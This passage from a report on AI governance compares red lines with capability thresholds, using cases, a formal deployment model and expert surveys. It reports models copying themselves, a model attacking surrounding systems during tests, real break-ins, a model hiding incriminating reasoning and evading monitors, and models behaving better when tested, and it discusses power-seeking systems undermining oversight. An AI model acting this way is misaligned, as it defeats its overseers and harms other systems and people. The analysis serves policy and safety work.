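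OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

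However, the refusal figure means that about one attempt in twelve got past Astra's training, so OpenAI relies on further defences to stop those attempts, including monitoring the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

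OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing, but it made the release decision itself. The public release came 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about Critical.

### How much can six cases show?

| Case | Limit | Who tested the model | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
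| Fudan study, December 2024 | Red line on self-replication | Outside researchers | Two models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials | More research, no withdrawal |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 and February 2026 | Red and yellow lines | Outside researchers | No red results in 2025, several yellow | Recommendations and new safety methods |
| Concordia AI's monitor, August 2026 | "Key threshold" | Outside organisation | Several models crossed it | A public warning |
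| Anthropic and OpenAI, summer 2025 | Capability thresholds for biology | The developers | Could not rule out that models had reached them | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | No specific line, dual-use concerns | The developer and vetted partners | Risks serious enough for caution | Staged access, then full release of the weights |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2026 | Beijing line on cyberattacks, OpenAI's Critical threshold | The developers and outside investigators | Real break-ins during tests, and later a Critical model | Training pauses, tighter controls and a lawsuit, then the release of Astra |

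In the first three cases, the testers had no control over the models, and nothing happened to the models as a direct result of the findings. In the other three, the developers controlled the models and changed how they trained or released them. Most of the red line findings came from outsiders and all the capability threshold findings came from developers, so these cases can't clearly show whether the response depended on the type of limit or on who controlled the models.

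Two of the cases suggest that control over the model matters more than which term a developer uses. Z.AI uses red and yellow lines, but it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights without announcing that the model had crossed one. Anthropic investigated its break-ins even though it had no threshold for hacking. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and developers choose which findings to publish, so the table would not include a crossing that a company discovered but did not disclose.

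The dangers also differ too much for a fair comparison of how strict the responses were. Copying files on a laboratory computer calls for a less urgent response than breaking into another company, whether the limit is called a red line or a threshold.

Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GLM-5.3 and Astra were all released to the public, so caution in these cases meant safeguards or a delay, not a permanent ban. The Beijing scientists had asked for red lines that a government defines in advance and is prepared to enforce. None of these cases involved such a line, so they provide no evidence about how well one would work.

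## Do the two terms imply different ways of governing?

It is too early to know from experience whether prohibitions and conditional limits govern AI differently, but the rules themselves can be compared by which models they allow, what they require developers to prove, and who can change them.

### The case for a real difference

A developer may release a model that reaches a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough, but a red line prohibits the capability regardless of safeguards. This difference affects how a developer spends its money. A company that expects its next model to reach a threshold has a reason to invest in safeguards, because they will let it release the model. If the same level of capability is a red line, the company has to keep the ability out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data, or give up the model.

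Behavioural red lines, which prohibit actions by the AI system itself, also change what a developer has to prove. In their World Economic Forum article, Stuart Russell and his co-authors want developers to give high-confidence guarantees that a system will stay within such lines. They discuss nine candidates, among them bans on copying itself, breaking into computers, physically attacking people, impersonating a human and defaming real people. (They stress that putting a line on the list doesn't mean they recommend it as law.)

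Ideally, a behavioural red line would be clear enough to measure, cover only conduct that is obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere at all times. Several of the nine do not meet all of these criteria. For example, countries define defamation differently and disagree about which groups discrimination law should protect.

Russell and his co-authors also want compliance to be difficult. If a developer could comply by adding a simple filter to a model's outputs, the line would do little to improve safety engineering. Their gold standard is formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that software has a certain property. They would also accept other approaches, such as a safety case, and they recommend built-in safeguards in case the argument for safety is wrong.

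Under an if-then commitment, by contrast, a developer must add protections only once tests suggest that a model is dangerous. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines argue in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* that developers must prove safety first, because fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. After such a loss, there may be nobody able to impose a penalty.

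The two ideas also have different histories. Red lines come from arms control and humanitarian law, while risk thresholds come from industries that accept some danger and decide how much is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues trace the methods behind these thresholds to nuclear power and aerospace, particularly to a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers divided a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates.

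This history seems to explain only partly why states draw red lines and developers draw thresholds. Only states can sign a weapons treaty, and engineers know their own machines best, but in older industries government agencies commonly set the thresholds. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in all four, which companies then have to show they meet. In the United States, the operator of a nuclear reactor must keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the risk of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times as strict as the American one.

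Thresholds that a company writes for itself are therefore peculiar to AI at its current stage, and this may change. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major dam failures earlier in the decade.

Arms control uses numerical limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons outright but lets each country keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medical research and protection against attack. This limit helps inspectors tell a legitimate stock from an arsenal.

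The red lines that states draw are also mostly not the kind that AI scientists have asked for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Their prohibitions address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so regulators usually cannot enforce them until harm has occurred. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

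### The case for treating them as the same

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, used "red line" for two kinds of rule within a few months in 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which he co-wrote, uses the term for an if-then commitment, a point in a company's own policy at which the developer must pause and work out how to make the system safe before continuing. He and the other organisers of the Oxford survey told participants that a red line applies "regardless of mitigations".

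Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, use "threshold" for both kinds of rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* discusses limits on compute, capability and risk as tools for preventing "intolerable" outcomes, and recommends combining them because each is unreliable alone. The researchers say they don't draw red lines for such outcomes. Yet they recommend that some thresholds apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can trick their way past nearly all safeguards or remove them with further training. Under the survey's definition, such a threshold is a red line.

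For other dangers, the Berkeley researchers prefer conditions. They think a strict capability threshold could stop a model's development or release if studies can measure how much it helps people build weapons. Misinformation depends more on how people use a model, so they would restrict certain applications or require safeguards instead of halting development. They choose between a prohibition and a condition according to the danger, but use the same term for both.

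The same five researchers, Newman and colleagues, write in their article on AI releases that a plan for a model approaching an intolerable threshold must "include saying no". Jackson and colleagues connect the terms differently, seeing laws such as California's SB 53 as part of a shift towards "enforceable 'red lines' grounded in measurable risk thresholds". On this view, the threshold provides the measurement that makes a red line enforceable.

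This evidence shows that experts often use the two terms interchangeably, but not that the rules they describe are equivalent, since people can use one term for two different things.

### The rules in formal terms

Let *c* be a model's capability for some dangerous task, and *T* the threshold. Let *m* be the strength of its safeguards, and *M* the strength the developer has promised. Three possible rules for deployment are then:

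- **If-then rule:** the developer may deploy the model if *c* < *T* or *m* ≥ *M*.
- **Red line on capability:** the developer may deploy the model only if *c* < *T*, whatever *m* is.
- **Red line on outcomes:** the developer may deploy the model only if *P*(harm | *c*, *m*) ≤ *L*. Here *P* is the probability of harm given the model's capability and safeguards, and *L* is the highest probability society will accept.

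An example with invented numbers shows where these rules agree. Suppose each point of capability adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and safeguards remove a share *m* of this risk. The probability is then *c* × (1 − *m*) / 100,000. If society accepts at most 40 in 100,000, a model without safeguards reaches the limit at 40 points, so *T* = 40. The developer has promised safeguards that remove at least half the risk, so *M* = 50%.

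| Model | Capability | Risk removed by safeguards | Remaining risk per 100,000 | If-then rule | Red line on capability | Red line on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0% | 30 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| B | 50 | 30% | 35 | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| C | 80 | 50% | 40 | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| D | 160 | 50% | 80 | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |

The if-then rule and the red line on outcomes give the same result for models A and C but different results for B and D. The promised 50% cut in risk is stricter than necessary for B and too lenient for D, which is so capable that halving its risk still leaves it at twice the limit.

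The developer can remove the disagreement by making its promise depend on capability. For any model above 40 points, it can set *M* = 1 − 40/*c*, so that safeguards have to remove 20% of the risk at 50 points, 50% at 80 points and 75% at 160 points. The if-then rule then allows exactly the same models as the red line on outcomes. The same method works with more realistic formulas, as long as extra capability never lowers the risk and better safeguards never raise it. For each level of capability, the developer finds the weakest safeguards that keep the risk within the limit and promises at least those. Company frameworks with several levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, are a rough version of this.

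The red line on capability differs because it forbids model C even though C's risk is within the limit. This may be less wasteful than it looks, because the example assumes that everyone knows how well the safeguards work. Suppose a model has 300 points and testers estimate that its safeguards remove 90% of the risk, leaving an acceptable risk of 30 in 100,000. If the safeguards really remove only 80%, the risk is 60 in 100,000.

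The Berkeley paper suggests that developers could require the top of the uncertainty range, not just the average estimate, to stay below a threshold. A red line on capability is the most cautious version of this approach, because it assumes that safeguards do not reduce risk at all. That assumption is sensible for an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards, but needlessly strict for a model whose safeguards have proved reliable.

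A conditional rule can also turn into a prohibition. If the best known safeguards remove 90% of the risk, no model above 400 points can meet the limit in the example. Safeguards that remove 95% would raise that ceiling to 800 points, but they would not change a red line on capability.

Behavioural red lines fit the third rule if the limit applies to the forbidden behaviour instead of harm and is close to zero. If the limit is exactly zero, even a model with very little dangerous ability needs perfect safeguards, so the capability threshold plays no role. Tests can't show that safeguards are perfect, however many a model passes, which is why supporters of behavioural red lines put so much weight on proof.

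### Translating two of the Beijing red lines

The IDAIS red line on weapons of mass destruction rules out AI systems that substantially increase people's ability to design them. To turn the biological part of this line into an if-then rule, somebody has to fill in what the statement leaves open:

1. **The people.** The rule might cover anyone with a basic scientific education.
2. **The comparison.** The Berkeley paper warns against using only existing AI models as the baseline, since that baseline would rise with each release. A search engine is a steadier choice.
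3. **The meaning of "substantially".** The Berkeley researchers define a substantial increase as one that is more than just detectable. They would set the limit at about that level, to leave a margin before the danger becomes severe. A regulator might choose a doubling of people's success rate.
4. **The standard for safeguards.** With its safeguards on, and with experts trying to get round them, the model must not double the success rate.
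5. **The consequence.** The developer may not release the model until it meets that standard.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4 out of 100 volunteers with a search engine can produce a design that experts consider workable. The threshold is then 8. With an unprotected version of the model, 20 volunteers succeed, so the model has crossed the threshold and needs safeguards. The developer may release the model if only 6 succeed once the safeguards are on, but has to wait if 12 do.

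The result is close to OpenAI's High threshold for biology but narrower than the Beijing line, which covers every AI system, including those a company keeps for internal use. A regulator could close this gap by applying the rule to internal use as well. The translation does not require that a company set the numbers or judge the results.

The red line on power seeking, which forbids an AI system to "unduly" increase its power, is much harder to translate into an if-then rule, which needs a dangerous capability to measure. But an AI system would gain power through planning, persuasion, handling money and operating computers, which are abilities customers pay for. A threshold low enough to cover every system that could seek power would also cover most useful AI agents.

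The word "unduly" cannot be replaced by a number either, because it depends on authorisation rather than the amount. An agent that spends $50,000 on computing power with its employer's approval has done nothing wrong, while one that secretly takes $50 worth may have crossed the line.

Safeguards also work differently against a power-seeking system. A person who wants a weapon attacks a model's safeguards from outside, and testers can hire experts to imitate that person. A power-seeking system would itself work against the people and programs that oversee it, so the same safeguards would weaken as the system became more capable. A developer therefore could not treat *c* and *m* as separate quantities.

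Finally, an if-then commitment works only if people can still respond once its condition is met. A system that had gained enough power might be able to stop them.

Supporters of the Global Call suggest in the OECD article that a list of special cases could clarify the definition of power seeking. They expect self-replication to be easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. Such a list makes a partial translation between the two terms possible. For example, if a model gives itself permissions that nobody granted it in any of 1,000 test runs, its developer might have to keep it away from the systems that manage permissions. OpenAI ran this type of test when it checked whether Astra would attack surrounding systems.

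Still, a list covers only the ways of gaining power that somebody has thought of, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. Regulators would also need the general prohibition to justify adding new cases to the list and acting on a case that nobody had foreseen.

### What experts and AI researchers prefer

Experts in the Oxford survey rated the two kinds of limit separately. On average, they agreed that there should be capability thresholds (1.13 on a scale from −2 to 2) and that there should be red lines (1.01). Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate 98 statements; 166 took part and 116 completed the survey. The published breakdown by country names only the United States, Britain, France and Canada and groups everyone else as "others", so the results provide little evidence about opinion in China.

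The experts wanted a stronger response to a red line than to a capability threshold:

| Statement | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| The limit should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| The limit should help decide whether to withdraw or shut down a deployed system | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| A company that exceeds the limit should tell its board | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| It should tell an independent public body | 1.16 | 1.35 |
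| It should tell the government | 1.04 | 1.26 |

The gap is largest for pausing development. The statement that capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause was also one of those experts disagreed on most. The gaps for reporting are small, and Schuett and colleagues did not test whether any of the differences could be due to chance. The questionnaire's definitions also made this result more likely.

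The experts also had doubts about the rules themselves. They agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability (1.13), so they doubted that anyone could yet specify *M* in the if-then rule. They were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically lead to a decision such as a ban on deployment, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. This unreliability is a problem for any red line on outcomes. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

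For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided over whether red lines were a good response.

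The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should "trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". That response could be either a ban or a large set of new safeguards, so many companies' capability thresholds would qualify. The researchers therefore disagreed less about prohibitions than about whether to fix any limit in advance. One company researcher, explaining doubts about red lines, criticised "any capability threshold in the near term" because a model might reach it without much happening.

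Another company researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". A former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule can't account for circumstances, but everyone can see what it requires.

Five of the 25 researchers clearly preferred transparency, often without being asked about it. They suggested, for example, that companies should have to report their progress in automating research and reveal more about the models they use internally. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve more AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a red line or threshold that applies only to public release will not cover some of the most important models.

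Transparency can't fully replace a limit, because somebody still has to decide when to act on a report. But it would help with whichever kind of limit a government chose. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to classify their positions.

### Vagueness

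Thresholds in the companies' frameworks are often worded no more precisely than red lines, which critics fault for vague words such as "unduly". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published an authoritative and universally accepted set of the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul to identify. The Berkeley paper says that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict about a model, which is a good standard for both red lines and thresholds.

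Defenders of red lines can reply that many laws use vague words, such as "reasonable", which courts make more precise case by case. This works for limits on how people use AI, because there are many small cases to learn from, but it works badly for catastrophes, where the first case may be the one the rule was supposed to prevent.

Defenders of thresholds can argue that engineers will replace vague words with measurements as their tests improve. This is plausible for weapons, where researchers can count how many people complete a task, but less so for power seeking, where people would still have to decide which increases in power are acceptable even with a better test.

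### Verification

A red line on capability is easier to verify than an if-then rule, although critics often assume the opposite. To check a red line, an inspector needs to know only what the model can do, while an if-then rule also requires knowing how well the safeguards work, which may change whenever somebody finds a new way around them. Under either rule, tests can miss a capability.

Behavioural red lines are the hardest to verify. As the OECD article points out, measuring how often a model misbehaves on ordinary requests is not enough, because attackers search for the rare requests that make it fail. Putting the burden of proof on developers protects the public when nobody knows whether a system is safe, but it doesn't make safety easier to prove.

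Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal that would require developers to provide guarantees against events that are unacceptable in any circumstances, and to estimate probabilities for other risks. A regulator could then reserve behavioural red lines for a few extreme dangers and use thresholds for the rest.

Whichever rule applies, it needs an independent check. Of the 98 statements in the Oxford survey, experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

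Inspectors also need the power to act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost none of the public bodies set up to evaluate AI in those jurisdictions can act on what they find. A red line that such a body monitored would be no stronger in practice than a company's threshold.

### Limits that move

A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a red line drawn too late is useless, but OpenAI's GPT-2 shows the danger of drawing one too early. In 2019 the company at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. GPT-2 was far weaker than the chatbots people now use every day, so a permanent red line at its level would have banned all of them.

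Capability thresholds are easier to correct than red lines, but also easier to weaken. A company that finds its own threshold inconvenient can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The experts in the Oxford survey wanted thresholds to be enforceable by governments (1.46) and "future-proof" (1.47), which Schuett and colleagues take to mean frequently updated. These goals are compatible if the company that has to obey a threshold is not the one that updates it. For example, an American nuclear operator needs outside approval to loosen a safety limit.

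A limit controlled by the state can still change, as China's "three red lines" for property developers showed. Both red lines and capability thresholds therefore need a public procedure for changing them, with evidence that outsiders can examine.

The choice of words may still affect how often governments change a limit. A government that abandons a declared red line looks weak, as Obama did over Syria, so it has a reason to resist companies that want an exception, but also to keep a line that turns out to be in the wrong place. It can revise a technical threshold with less embarrassment, whether it does so because of new evidence or lobbying.
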